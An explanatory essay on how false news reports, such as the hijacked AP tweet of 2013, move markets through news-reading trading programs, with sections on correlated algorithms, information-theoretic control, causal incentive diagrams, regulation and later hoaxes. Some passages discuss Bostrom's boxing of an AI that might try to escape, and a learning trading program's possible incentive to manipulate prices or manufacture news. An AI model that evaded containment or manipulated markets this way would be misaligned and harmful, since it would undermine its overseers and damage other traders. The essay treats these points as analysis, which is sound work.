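Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were also in that directory. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the debugging file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

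The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy didn't blame the code that wrote the debugging output, which was correct until the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler "serves two masters", in his words, and couldn't specify whose authority it was using for each task. He called it a confused deputy because it used one master's authority to carry out the other's request.

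A news-reading algorithm is in a similar position. The trading firm gives it permission to sell, but people outside the firm write the text that determines when it sells. A hacker with AP's password could trigger sales by every firm whose program acted on AP's tweets, without having permission to trade for any of them.

Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the customer would then have needed to give it a capability for that file, which the customer didn't have.

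Capabilities would not have stopped a program from selling on the false tweet. The hackers never named an account or an order, so a capability system would have had nothing to block. They posted a claim, and the firm had set up its program to sell whenever it read a claim like that. The compiler could do its whole job without letting customers choose to overwrite the billing file, but a news-reading algorithm can't do its job unless other people's words influence when it sells.

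*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines when a program is free of such attacks and relates that definition to a standard security property called information-flow integrity. Roughly, this property requires that data from untrusted sources not affect results that need to be trustworthy. A news-reading algorithm violates it by design whenever a stranger's text can trigger a trade. The firm can decide how much influence to give each source, but it can't eliminate that influence and still trade on the news.

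An outsider who writes to the feed can only trigger responses that the program already has, so no tweet could make the news program sell more than ten contracts or transfer the firm's money. The hackers would also have needed some idea of the program's rules to predict what it would do, although the response to a reported attack on the president was not hard to guess.

### A fast path from a post to a price

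Without news-reading programs, a false post affects prices only after people have read it, believed it and traded. A program that reads posts adds a second path, in which it scores the post and places an order based on the score, and the order affects the price. This increases the coupling between social media and the market, the degree to which changes in one produce changes in the other.

The extra coupling also affects firms that don't use the feed, because programs like the price program react to other traders' sales. Even if a program's owner refused to use social media because it was unreliable, a tweet can now affect the program through other traders' orders.

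A program's speed matters more the sooner a denial arrives. In the AP tweet crash, people had about two minutes to sell before the first clear denial, so a program would have gained only a modest head start. If AP had denied the report after ten seconds, few people would have sold by hand, but fast programs would have finished selling.

The path can also turn into a loop. News outlets report falls in the market, and a program that reads "shares plunge" may sell again. Suppose that sales on a false report push an index down by 4 points, and that each point of decline leads to headlines that cause another half a point of selling. The further falls are 2 points, 1 point, half a point and so on, and the total approaches 8 points. In general, if each point leads to *g* more points, the total is

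total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − *g*)

With *g* at 0.9, the same first fall of 4 points grows to 40. If *g* is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and the fall continues until enough buyers arrive or the exchange pauses trading. These numbers are invented. The 2013 fall lasted only about two minutes, so journalists had little time to write about it, but momentum programs create the same kind of loop without headlines.

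An added input can create a loop when the program's own orders can affect what it reads next. A program that trades wheat futures on weather forecasts has a wide connection to the world, but the forecasts don't create a loop because its orders don't change the weather.

### Many programs on one feed

Suppose 100 programs each have a 0.1 probability of selling one unit on any given day. Together they sell an average of 10 units a day, but the variation from day to day depends on whether they react to the same thing.

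If the programs act independently, the standard deviation of the total, a measure of its typical distance from the average, is

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3 units

If they all follow one feed, then either all of them sell or none does. The average is still 10 units, but the standard deviation is

100 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 30 units

There are cases in between. Say that each program follows the shared feed on some occasions and an independent source of its own on the others:

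| How often each program follows the shared feed | Average units sold | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 3 |
| One time in ten | 10 | 4.2 |
| Half the time | 10 | 15.2 |
| Always | 10 | 30 |

Independent programs would together sell 30 units or more on about one day in 40 million, while programs that all follow one feed would sell 100 units on one day in ten.

In the earlier example of an amplified fall, the first seller sold 2,000 E-mini contracts. If one unit is 20 contracts, 100 independent programs sell a total of 200 contracts on an average day, which wouldn't use up the buyers at even one price step in that example. When all 100 sell together, they sell 2,000. Market makers' programs may well follow the same feed and withdraw their buy orders at the same time, which would make the fall deeper.

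None of the 100 firms would notice the danger in its own records, because each program sells one unit on 10% of days in every row of the table. A firm that tested its program alone, or a supervisor who inspected the programs one at a time, could not tell the harmless case from the dangerous one.

Adding traders reduces the variation relative to the average only if the traders differ. With 10,000 independent programs, the average is 1,000 units and the standard deviation is 30, or 3% of the average. If all 10,000 follow one feed, the standard deviation is 3,000 units, or three times the average, the same ratio as with 100 programs.

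The brief price moves after RavenPack's scoring errors are some evidence that this happens on a small scale, since all its customers received the same wrong score at once.

Trading programs shared an input long before any of them read the news, because they could all see prices. A program that adds a source nobody else uses becomes less like the others, which makes their combined trading steadier. The effect on the market therefore depends on which inputs firms add. A firm that buys the same scores as its rivals, or follows the same famous account, makes simultaneous selling more likely.

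### More control with the same orders

Added inputs can help a program as well as expose it. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proved a limit on how much they can help. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured a controller's success by how far it reduces uncertainty about the state of the thing it controls. They measured uncertainty by entropy:

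H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system X is in state x. A fair coin that nobody has looked at has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that is certainly heads has an entropy of 0.

They compared two kinds of control. An open-loop controller acts without observing the system, like a heater on a timer. A closed-loop controller observes the system first. What it learns is the mutual information I(X; C), the number of bits that the controller's state C reveals about the system's state X. Their theorem is

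ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

The left side is the entropy that the closed-loop controller removes. ΔH(open) is the most that a controller could remove without observing anything. Each bit of observation therefore lets the controller remove at most one additional bit of entropy.

In their simplest example, a system is in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. A controller that can't see the state can't reduce the uncertainty, because a random bit is just as random after a flip. A controller that sees the state has the same two actions, but it can flip the state when it is 1 and leave it alone when it is 0. The result is always 0, so one bit of observation has removed one bit of uncertainty.

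The same arithmetic applies to a trading program. Suppose the program always holds one contract, either bought or sold, and can only keep or reverse that position. Call the state 0 if the position will gain from the next price move and 1 if it will lose, with both equally likely. Without news, reversing the position changes nothing on average. If a news feed reveals the direction of the next move, the program can reverse only the losing positions, so it always gains from the move.

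Real feeds are sometimes wrong. In a longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, let the sensor report the wrong state with probability *e*. For a state that starts out evenly balanced, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that the sensor is wrong | Uncertainty removed (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0 |
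| 100% | 1.00 |

A sensor that is always wrong removes as much uncertainty as a perfect one. But with the same flipping rule, the system always ends in state 1 instead of state 0, and the trader always loses. The theorem is limited to entropy, which measures how predictable an outcome is, and a predictable loss has an entropy of 0. Touchette and Lloyd noted that reducing entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient.

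A program may have learned from years of honest reports that a source is wrong 1% of the time. That error rate no longer applies when a hacker chooses the message. The program then switches from a winning position to a losing one as reliably as it would normally switch from a losing position to a winning one.

#### When one bit is worth more than one bit

The longer paper defines the baseline more explicitly. ΔH(open) is the most entropy that blind control could remove from any starting distribution, not just the system's actual one. The following example, with made-up rules, shows why this matters.

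A dial has four equally likely positions, so its entropy is 2 bits. Button A moves the dial from position 2 to position 1 and leaves it alone in any other position. Button B moves it from 3 or 4 to 1, from 1 to 3, and from 2 to 4. Pressing either button without looking leaves the dial at position 1 with probability 1/2, and at 3 and 4 with probability 1/4 each. That distribution has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so a blind press removes half a bit.

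Now suppose a sensor shows whether the dial is in the lower or upper half, which is one bit of information. The operator presses A for the lower half and B for the upper half, and the dial always ends at position 1. This removes 2 bits of uncertainty, 1.5 more than a blind press did. The theorem still holds, because a blind press of A on a dial known to be at 1 or 2 would remove 1 bit, and the sensor's bit raises the limit to 2. But the one-bit observation improved the result by more than one bit, because it made an existing button far more effective. Someone who tries to contain a program by rationing its information could underestimate how much a small amount will help it.

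A controller also needs a continuing supply of information. In a simulation, Touchette and Lloyd steadied a chaotic equation by observing its value and making small adjustments from step 50 onward. When they switched off the control at step 150, the instability returned at once. If uncertainty about a system doubles at every step, a controller whose actions can't reduce it needs at least one new bit per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. A trading program's knowledge of a moving market goes out of date in a similar way, so firms have a reason to add live feeds instead of relying on what the program learned earlier.

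### Limiting actions or limiting information

A similar choice between restricting what a program does and restricting what it reads comes up in debates about advanced AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed how people might control an AI far more capable than they are. Among the methods that limit an AI's abilities, he distinguished "boxing", which restricts its contact with the outside world, from "stunting", which weakens the AI itself, for example with slow hardware, little memory or limited data.

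Boxing and stunting overlap. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), boxing includes "informational" containment, which restricts the information that goes into the AI as well as what comes out. At the extreme, the AI would receive typed questions and could answer only yes or no. According to the same summary, this resembles limiting the AI's data, which is a form of stunting, so it is only roughly right to treat boxing as a limit on outputs and stunting as a limit on information.

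By these definitions, a program that can only place orders is boxed, with one opening for its actions. IEET uses buying and selling shares as an example of the more complex actions that an AI might take. A news-reading algorithm is hardly stunted in the information it receives, since its feed may carry anything that anyone publishes.

Bostrom's objection to limiting an AI's data applies well to trading. He imagined an AI given only facts about peptide chemistry and argued that data that look narrow may contain clues about much else. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, makes the same point about an AI that infers a lot from what seems like little access. Prices also look narrow but carry news indirectly, so removing a program's news feed would not cut it off from the news.

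Bostrom also saw a dilemma in stunting, since an AI with too little information is just unintelligent software and one with too much may be dangerous. Trading firms face a smaller version of this dilemma. If a firm lowers AP's source weight until hackers can't trigger a sale, its program will also miss AP's report of a real attack.

Bostrom, though, worried about an AI that would try to escape its box, so the restrictions protect people from the AI's own plans. A keyword program has no plans, and the danger comes from outsiders who can use it. Limiting its inputs would protect the program from them and protect other traders from the orders they could make it send.

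#### What a cap on orders achieves

Someone who favours confinement could reply that the order limit caps all these effects. If the news program sells its ten contracts, worth about $800,000, at the bottom of a 1% fall and buys them back after the recovery, it loses about $8,000, whether it reads one price or every newspaper in the world. On this view, if every order the program can send is harmless in every circumstance, it doesn't matter what triggers the order.

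This is a strong argument about the owner's losses, because no input can make the program exceed a limit that another system enforces. It's weaker about the market, because whether an order does harm depends on what everyone else is doing at that moment. Two hundred programs that each stay within a limit of ten contracts could together sell 2,000, and shared inputs make it more likely that they will sell at the same time.

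A cap also doesn't stop outsiders who control the feed from deciding when the program trades. If a firm allows its program ten trades a day at up to $8,000 each, those outsiders could cost the firm up to $80,000 a day while the program stays within its limits. The firm might be able to afford this, and a low cap would keep the loss small, but it would also limit what the firm earns on true news.

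Another reply is that adding sensors to a thermostat doesn't make it able to plan. A thermostat with 50 thermometers has more information about the house than one with a single thermometer, but it still only switches the heating on and off. This seems right, since a system can be correlated with the world without making plans about it. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) treats the bound on control as only an early step toward answering whether successful systems must contain a model of their surroundings.

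But steering doesn't require the thermostat to plan anything. A person who holds a lit match under the thermometer can switch off the heating in the whole house. If there were more thermometers around the neighbourhood, and any one of them could trigger the switch, more people could do this.

### Knowing about an event and being able to change it

One could still worry that a program that profits from news of attacks would have a reason to cause them. Everitt and colleagues provide a way to check this with causal influence diagrams. A diagram contains a decision, the things the decision-maker might care about (called utilities), and other variables. An arrow from one to another means the first directly affects the second, and an arrow into the decision means the decision-maker can see that variable before choosing. The arrows never form a closed loop.

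In one of their examples, an algorithm chooses posts to show a user and earns a reward for clicks. The user's original opinions affect the clicks, so information about them helps the algorithm, but it can't change them because they existed before it chose any posts. The posts can change the user's later opinions, which also affect the clicks. The algorithm may therefore have an incentive to make the user more emotional if emotional users click more predictably.

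A diagram of the false tweet needs six items and these arrows:

- A real attack and a hack of AP's account can each affect the tweet.
- The tweet affects the program's order, because the program reads it.
- The real attack, the tweet (through other traders) and the program's own order all affect the later price.
- The order and the later price determine the program's profit.

Everitt and colleagues proved simple tests for four properties that a variable can have. A variable has value of information if knowing it before deciding would improve the best attainable result. It has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. It has value of control if the decision-maker would gain from being able to set it. It has an instrumental control incentive if the decision-maker can improve or worsen its result by influencing the variable through its decision. The survey *Causal Machine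 Learning* (2022) informally describes this last property as concerning what the agent is both interested in and able to control.

Applying the tests to the diagram gives the following results, where "possible" means that the arrows allow the property, though it may be absent in a particular case:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
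|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | Possible | Possible | Possible | None |
| Hack of the account | Possible | Possible | Possible | None |
| Tweet | Possible | Possible | Possible | None |
| Later price | Does not apply | None | Possible | Possible |

The program could profit from knowing about an attack, and even more from controlling whether one happened. But it has no incentive to use its orders to cause one, because no arrow leads from its order to the attack. An instrumental control incentive requires a path from the decision through the variable to the utility.

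The hack has value of information because, once the program has received the tweet, information that hackers control the account lowers its estimated probability of a real attack, which changes the best order. If the program could observe the White House directly, it would no longer need information about the hack. The tweet would still be useful, because other traders' belief in it moves the price even if it is false.

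The response incentive on the hack is a formal version of steering. The program reacts to hackers through the same input that lets it react to a real attack. Everitt and colleagues give another example, a university's grade predictor that indirectly responds to applicants' race because it uses their high school as an input. Removing the high school from the inputs solves the problem. Removing the tweet from the trading program's inputs would also stop it from responding to the hack, but the program would then miss real attacks reported in tweets.

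#### Why an extra input adds no new path

Giving the program another input adds an arrow into its decision. A path from the decision through some variable to the profit can't use this arrow, because it would have to return to the decision and form a loop. So, by the path test, a new input never lets a program influence something it couldn't influence before. Reading about earthquakes, for example, gives a program no incentive to cause them. This supports the thermostat argument. It also supports confinement, because the firm's limits on actions keep the paths out of the decision few and short.

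A new input can still create an incentive to use an existing path. In the one-bit example, the controller's decision to flip always affected the final state. But when the controller couldn't see the bit, flipping and not flipping gave the same average result, so it had no incentive to prefer either. Once it could see the bit, it had a reason to prefer one over the other every time.

Even without a news feed, a trading program can affect its own profits by moving the price. If it already holds a position that gains from a fall, it can profit by selling and pushing the price down. For a very small program this effect is negligible because its orders barely move the market. A large one might use its feed to detect when market makers have withdrawn and the price is easy to push. The feed would then make price manipulation, which the program could already attempt, more profitable.

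In their example, Everitt and colleagues removed the algorithm's incentive to manipulate users by rewarding it for the clicks a separate model predicted instead of the clicks it received. Something similar happens when a firm trains a program by replaying old prices. These prices don't react to the program's orders, so the program can't learn that it can move the market. It might learn this if it keeps training with real trades.

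The diagrams show which incentives are possible but not how strong they are, so the same diagram describes a program that trades one contract and one that trades 75,000. Drawing them also requires knowing the causal arrows in advance, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams handle relationships that change over time poorly. The tests concern policies that are optimal for an objective, whereas a keyword program follows a fixed rule that may be far from optimal.

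The diagram above also shows only one decision, while a real program trades all day. Its sale lowers the price, journalists report the fall, other traders sell on the report, and the price falls further. The program's orders can then affect its profit through the headlines, so a program that learns from its results could have an incentive to create news. Whether it could profit from this would depend on how many contracts its owner allowed it to sell.

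## Limits on orders and checks on inputs since 2013

A trading firm or its regulator can try to prevent a bad sale by limiting orders or by checking the text that triggers them. By April 2013, US regulators required limits on orders, but each firm decided whether to check text, which is still the case.

### Limits on one firm's orders

For shares, the main US rule is the SEC's market access rule of November 2010. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers direct access. According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a broker's controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applies the limits to each customer and to the broker as a whole. A broker can set finer limits for one industry or share.

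Futures have similar rules. In April 2012 the CFTC required clearing firms, which guarantee their clients' trades, to limit every account by order size, position size (the number of contracts held) or a similar measure. The firms also had to screen automated orders by computer, as the CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) explains.

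These limits, like the ten-contract cap discussed earlier, protect a program's owner from ruin, but they would not have stopped a keyword program from selling on the false tweet of 23 April 2013. If a clearing firm let a client hold up to 500 E-mini contracts, a program that sold 50 would have used only a tenth of that limit.

Some brokers still apply the market access rule badly, according to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of its guidance for 2026, lists problems that include exempting some types of order from price checks and setting unreasonable capital limits for trading desks. FINRA also wants firms, when setting price and size limits, to consider how much liquidity is available and how long it takes to return. That would help during a false report, when market makers may have withdrawn.

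A kill switch cancels all of a program's waiting orders and blocks new ones until people allow trading to resume. The CFTC suggested that the trading firm, its clearing firm or the exchange could operate one. On 23 April 2013, a person would probably have pressed it too late, because prices reached their low in about two minutes. At Knight Capital in 2012, about 40 minutes reportedly passed before anyone intervened.

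### Pauses for everyone

Price bands and circuit breakers apply to all traders, whatever their reason for selling. The price band for a share follows its recent average price. In an example from the LULD Plan, the official website for the system, a $25 share can trade 5% either way, between $23.75 and $26.25. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes. According to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, the bands took effect for S&P 500 shares on 8 April 2013, two weeks before the AP tweet crash. Exxon Mobil and Apple fell about 1% in the crash, too little to reach a 5% limit.

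The market-wide circuit breaker has three levels, all measured from the previous day's close of the S&P 500, which was about 1,562.5.

| Fall from the previous close | Index level on 23 April | Further fall needed from the low | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1,453 | 110 points | 15 minutes |
| 13% | 1,359 | 204 points | 15 minutes |
| 20% | 1,250 | 313 points | Rest of the day |

The whole fall that afternoon was only about 15 points. The old version of the circuit breaker, which required a drop of at least 10% in the Dow, wouldn't have halted trading either.

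Futures exchanges had faster controls. Bryan Durkin of CME Group told the CFTC's advisory committee that CME's "velocity logic" and "stop logic" automatically stop trading after certain sudden moves but had not done so on 23 April (CFTC, 2013). Chuck Vice of ICE said that his exchange's controls were meant for shorter bursts, particularly when there were too few orders to absorb them. The AP tweet crash was therefore too small to trigger the limits on share prices, and it happened too slowly to trigger the controls on futures.

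Exchanges could lower the thresholds for halting trading. If trading had stopped for five minutes once the index was down 0.5%, the first clear denial would have arrived during the pause. But the rule would also stop trading after a surprise interest-rate decision, when the new price might be right. Cliff Lewis, another committee member, asked how far prices ought to have moved if there really had been an explosion at the White House. He couldn't say, and thought the government should work it out.

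A circuit breaker halts trading whether the news is true or false. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes the market-wide halts of 9 March 2020, when investors were reacting to two real events, the spread of Covid-19 and a collapse in the oil price. A halt is most useful when someone can disprove a report within minutes, as AP's staff could.

The CFTC's 2013 release also mentioned a proposal to replace continuous trading with auctions about every half second. This would remove much of the advantage of being a few microseconds faster than other traders. But about 264 auctions would have taken place in the 132 seconds between the false tweet and the first clear denial, so they would have done little to stop people or programs from selling in response to the tweet.

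### Securing the account and checking who posted

In May 2013, a month after the crash, Twitter began offering a second login step, in which users enter a password and then a code sent to their phone. This would have made the attack on AP harder. But a fake login page can ask for the code too, and a code sent to one phone is awkward for a newsroom where several people share an account. Trading firms also couldn't see which news organisations had turned on the second step.

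CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wanted companies penalized for weak account security. HuffPost's *Companies That Get Hacked Should Be Fined, Regulator Says* reports that he asked the agency's lawyers whether a hacked company could be breaking a law against recklessly letting out misleading information. The CFTC had no authority over AP or Twitter, so any new rule would have covered only firms that traded in its markets. Chilton admitted to the committee that something similar had happened at the CFTC.

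Evelyn Fuhrer compared the problem to disaster recovery. She said companies would have to accept that hacking would happen and prepare for it, as they had done with floods and terrorist threats twenty years earlier. For a firm that trades on news, this would mean planning for a trusted account to post something false.

A program can start by checking an item's provenance, which is verified information about who published it and through which channel. Checking the account's name would not have helped in 2013, because the tweet came from AP's real account. Comparing the tweet with AP's newswire would have been more useful, because the wire never carried the report. A mismatch can reveal a stolen account, but a match doesn't show that a report is true, since AP could make the same mistake in both places.

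Digital signatures could make the check stronger. A publisher would attach to each post a code that only its secret key can produce, and anyone could verify it. Hackers who had only the Twitter password could not sign a post. But if AP's publishing software signed everything automatically, hackers who got into that software could sign their posts too. A signature also would not have helped in the United Airlines case, where Bloomberg had correctly labelled the item's source and traders still sold.

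### Waiting for another source

Firms with more demanding programs seem to have stayed out of the crash because those programs looked for corroboration, which is confirmation from a source that did not take the claim from the first source. The programs Rogow described looked for other verified sources and clusters of tweets, and checked where tweets were coming from and how the broader market was moving. When none of these supported AP's tweet, the programs triggered their own kill switches.

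This is the best evidence that checking inputs worked on the day, but Rogow doesn't name the firms or say how many there were, and a firm that avoided a loss has good reason to talk about it. A kill switch cancels a program's waiting orders, including its offers to buy, so if any of these firms were market makers, the check that protected them also made the market less liquid just as other traders were selling.

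#### What a minute of silence shows

A worked example shows why another source is so valuable. All the numbers are invented. As in the earlier example, a tweet from AP about an explosion that injured the president has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, there is only a 0.1 chance that every other news outlet stays silent for a minute, because reporters work inside the White House and television cameras stand outside. If it is false, the chance of silence is 0.98, with the remaining 0.02 covering an outlet that repeats the report by mistake. After a minute of silence, the probability that the report is true is:

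(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.05 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 0.09

In the earlier examples, selling breaks even at a 40% chance that the report is true, or 25% if the report could cause a 3% fall. At 9%, selling would lose money on average in either case. If another outlet reports the explosion within the minute, the probability rises to about 98%.

A shorter wait is much less informative, because other journalists need time to write.

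| Length of silence | Chance of silence if true | Chance of silence if false | Probability that the report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50% |
| 10 seconds | 0.9 | 0.995 | 47% |
| 30 seconds | 0.5 | 0.99 | 34% |
| 60 seconds | 0.1 | 0.98 | 9% |

Silence from other outlets is good evidence that a story is false only when they would quickly report it if it were true. If AP reports that the head of a medium-sized company is resigning, other outlets might not report it for an hour. A program that first gave the story a 99% chance of being true would still give it about 99% after a minute of silence. A firm could therefore apply the waiting period only to claims about events that many people could see for themselves.

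#### Retweets and falling prices

A retweet doesn't corroborate AP's report, because the person who sends it is usually repeating the claim without checking it independently. Suppose AP's tweet has a 0.95 chance of collecting 50 retweets within a minute whether it is true or false. If the probability that the report is true was 50% before the retweets, it is still 50% afterward, so waiting for them delays the sale slightly without making it any safer.

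People can also fake retweets. John Lothian told the CFTC committee that some people created multiple Twitter accounts to amplify their messages about politics and markets. After the brokerage MF Global failed, he followed tweets about it and found that many were identical and seemed to come from automated accounts. He described a company that counted tweets and also rated the quality of the accounts behind them, so that a flood of messages alone would not produce a negative score.

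News outlets can copy each other too. Many newspapers and broadcasters subscribe to AP and repeat its reports. In the example above, suppose the chance that another outlet repeats a false AP report within a minute is 0.5 instead of 0.02. A second outlet's story then raises the probability that the report is true only from 50% to 64%. A well-designed program would ignore a second story that cites AP.

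Using prices to confirm news is risky for the same reason. A program that checked the index a few seconds after the tweet would have found little movement and might not have traded. A minute later it would have detected a fall, but the fall was not independent confirmation because the people selling had read the same tweet.

The location of tweets is better evidence because people near the White House could have heard an explosion. If people were tweeting from that part of Washington and none of them mentioned one, a program had a reason to doubt AP that did not depend on any other news organisation. An attacker could fake some eyewitness tweets, but would need to prepare the accounts in advance.

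#### The price of checking

Firms already bargained over delays far shorter than a minute. A working group of the Futures Industry Association (FIA), a trade body, found that trading firms and clearing firms negotiated over risk controls because these can slow down a trade. The CFTC cited this finding and worried that firms would cut their safeguards to gain speed in a "competitive race to the bottom."

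Waiting can cost a firm money even if half of such reports are false. With the earlier figures, a 3% gain on a real attack and a 1% loss on a false report, selling at once still gains 1% on average. Suppose that a firm that waits for another outlet gains only 1% on a real attack. Using the chances in the first example, its average gain is:

0.5 × 0.9 × 1% − 0.5 × 0.02 × 1% = 0.44%

The check cuts the chance of selling on a false report from 50% to 1% and the average profit by more than half. Firms don't pay for the losses their sales cause other investors, so voluntary checks are likely to be weaker than would be best for the market as a whole. But a firm that fears a very large loss or bad publicity may still wait.

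### What regulators did after the crash

A week after the crash, CFTC chairman Gary Gensler said it had reminded him how urgent it was to finish a document on automated trading that the agency had been preparing for "many moons" (Miedema, *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack*). The CFTC published the document in September 2013 as a concept release, which asks for public comment and imposes no duties.

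In a short section of the release, the CFTC cited the hacking of AP's account and asked how much automated systems used news and social media, and what checks firms ran on these sources. These were two of at least 100 questions, and most of the release was about orders, testing and supervision. The release also mentioned an industry recommendation that firms run "reasonability checks" on incoming market data. Such checks work well for prices, since a program can reject a price that is zero or far from the last trade, but they can't identify a false report of an explosion, because a true one would be just as unusual.

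Markets Media's *Futures Industry Responds To CFTC Concept Release* reports that the FIA's response drew on nearly 100 people from its member firms to describe the kill switches and other safeguards already in use.

In December 2015 the CFTC proposed binding rules called Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). Firms that traded their own money by algorithm would have had to register with the agency and use pre-trade risk controls, according to Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020). Trading firms argued that the rules would harm liquidity and competition in US futures markets. The commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the proposal in June 2020, as FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) reports.

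The Electronic Trading Risk Principles, which replaced proposed Regulation AT, put the duty on exchanges. Rosen (2020) reports that the CFTC adopted them on 8 December 2020 by four votes to one. Exchanges must try to prevent disruptions from electronic trading, apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders and promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT*, the agency did not prescribe particular controls when it proposed the principles, and it stressed that an exchange would not automatically be at fault if a disruption happened anyway. The 2013 questions about news and social media did not lead to any requirement in the final principles.

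#### Europe

Germany acted before the CFTC. In March 2013, a month before the AP tweet crash, its parliament approved a law requiring high-frequency trading firms to get a licence. EU-wide rules on algorithmic trading took effect in January 2018 as part of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. Under these rules, a firm must tell its regulator that it uses trading algorithms, test them, monitor them in real time and limit the price, value and volume of their orders. It must also have a kill function that can cancel all its waiting orders.

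The tests must cover stressed markets. A careful firm could include a false headline in its tests, but the rules don't require it. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand inputs designed to mislead them, but the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include trading.

#### AI and shared suppliers

Recent warnings have focused on AI models and the companies that supply them. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI trading models might take similar positions and make a shock worse. A March 2025 consultation report on AI in capital markets from IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, discussed firms' dependence on outside suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, raised the same concern that October. These warnings and recommendations did not create new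 rules for trading programs.

The warnings address part of the problem, because many programs that use one company's scores can make the same mistake at once, as those of RavenPack's customers did. But most traders who relied on AP's Twitter account had no contract for it, and a regulator that asked firms for a list of their suppliers could overlook a free public account that all their programs read.

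None of the US or EU rules described here specifies which sources a firm's trading program may read or how the firm must verify them. The CFTC does ban deception in its markets, including reckless deception, so a trader who posted a hoax to profit from futures would already be breaking the law. But the ban is unlikely to deter hackers abroad who want attention and place no trades.

### Should firms have to check what their programs read?

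Larry Tabb opposed new rules of this kind at the CFTC meeting. He argued that traders would always search the internet for information, and that they often can't know whether a report is a rumour until somebody disproves it. He asked whether exchanges were supposed to pause for three minutes at every price change while someone checked the news. Supurna Vedbrat said that programs that react only to prices can't distinguish a move that began with good information from one that began with bad information, and that a rule aimed at false news might damage ordinary algorithmic trading.

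Lothian thought the crash would solve the problem without any rule. He said traders who had acted on a single tweet had "learned a valuable lesson" and would look for the story elsewhere next time before trading. Some probably did, but a firm learns little from one loss if it can expect to profit from selling at once, even after accounting for false reports.

A rule requiring every firm to wait a minute before trading on an uncorroborated report of a national emergency could let firms check the report without losing their place to faster rivals. Enforcing it would be difficult because a regulator would have to define an emergency, decide which sources count as independent, and inspect the logs of firms, not all of which have to register now that Regulation AT has been withdrawn. During that minute, people could still sell by hand, and programs in other countries could still trade.

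If the rule named two approved outlets, every program would follow the same pair, and hackers who took over both accounts could make all the programs sell at once. A looser rule could require each firm to test its program against false reports from its most trusted source, record how the program responds, and decide in advance how much the program may trade before a second source confirms a report. Firms could still choose their own feeds, and the regulator could inspect the test records and trading limits after the next false report.

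## Later false reports that moved markets, 2017 to 2026

False reports have moved prices at least five times since the AP tweet crash. These cases involved shares, bitcoin and oil, and the two largest moves were several times bigger than the 1% fall in 2013.

| Date | False statement | How it entered | Price move | Time until correction | Evidence that programs traded on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
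| 23 April 2013 | Explosions at the White House injured the president | Hijacked AP account | S&P 500 down about 1%, regained within minutes | 132 seconds | Indirect |
| 10 October 2017 | Google is buying Apple for $9 billion | Test data on the Dow Jones newswire | Apple up about 1% at most, briefly | Headlines ran for two minutes; apology the same day | Two news sites' inference |
| 22 May 2023 | Explosion near the Pentagon | Fake image on social media | S&P 500 down about 0.3% for roughly ten minutes | Over an hour after the first post, but soon after traders noticed | One commentator's opinion |
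| 9 January 2024 | The SEC has approved bitcoin funds | Hijacked SEC account | Bitcoin up over $1,000, then down over $2,000 | About 15 minutes | None |
| 7 April 2025 | Trump is considering a 90-day tariff pause | Rumour on X, repeated by CNBC and Reuters | S&P 500 up over 7%, then nearly all lost | Between 20 minutes and an hour | None |
| 10 March 2026 | The US Navy has escorted a tanker through the Strait of Hormuz | The energy secretary's own account | US crude oil down as much as 19%, and 11.9% at settlement | Post deleted within minutes; denial the same afternoon | None |

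The last column is thin because nobody seems to have published order records for any of these events.

### False news from genuine accounts

In three of the later cases, the false item came from a source that a program would normally treat as reliable. The closest repeat of 2013 was the takeover of the SEC's account on X, formerly Twitter. The hackers posted, in the name of the SEC's chairman, that the agency had approved bitcoin exchange-traded funds, which let people invest in bitcoin through an ordinary share account. The Justice Department said bitcoin rose by $1,000, which was about 2% of its price at the time.

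The chairman was Gary Gensler, who had run the CFTC during the AP tweet crash. He denied the report from his personal account, according to Fortune (2024). Bitcoin News, a trade site, reports that the denial came 15 minutes after the post and that bitcoin then fell by more than $2,000, which would have left it below its price before the hoax. Some traders may have taken the denial as a sign that approval was less likely than they had thought, but the SEC approved the funds the next day.

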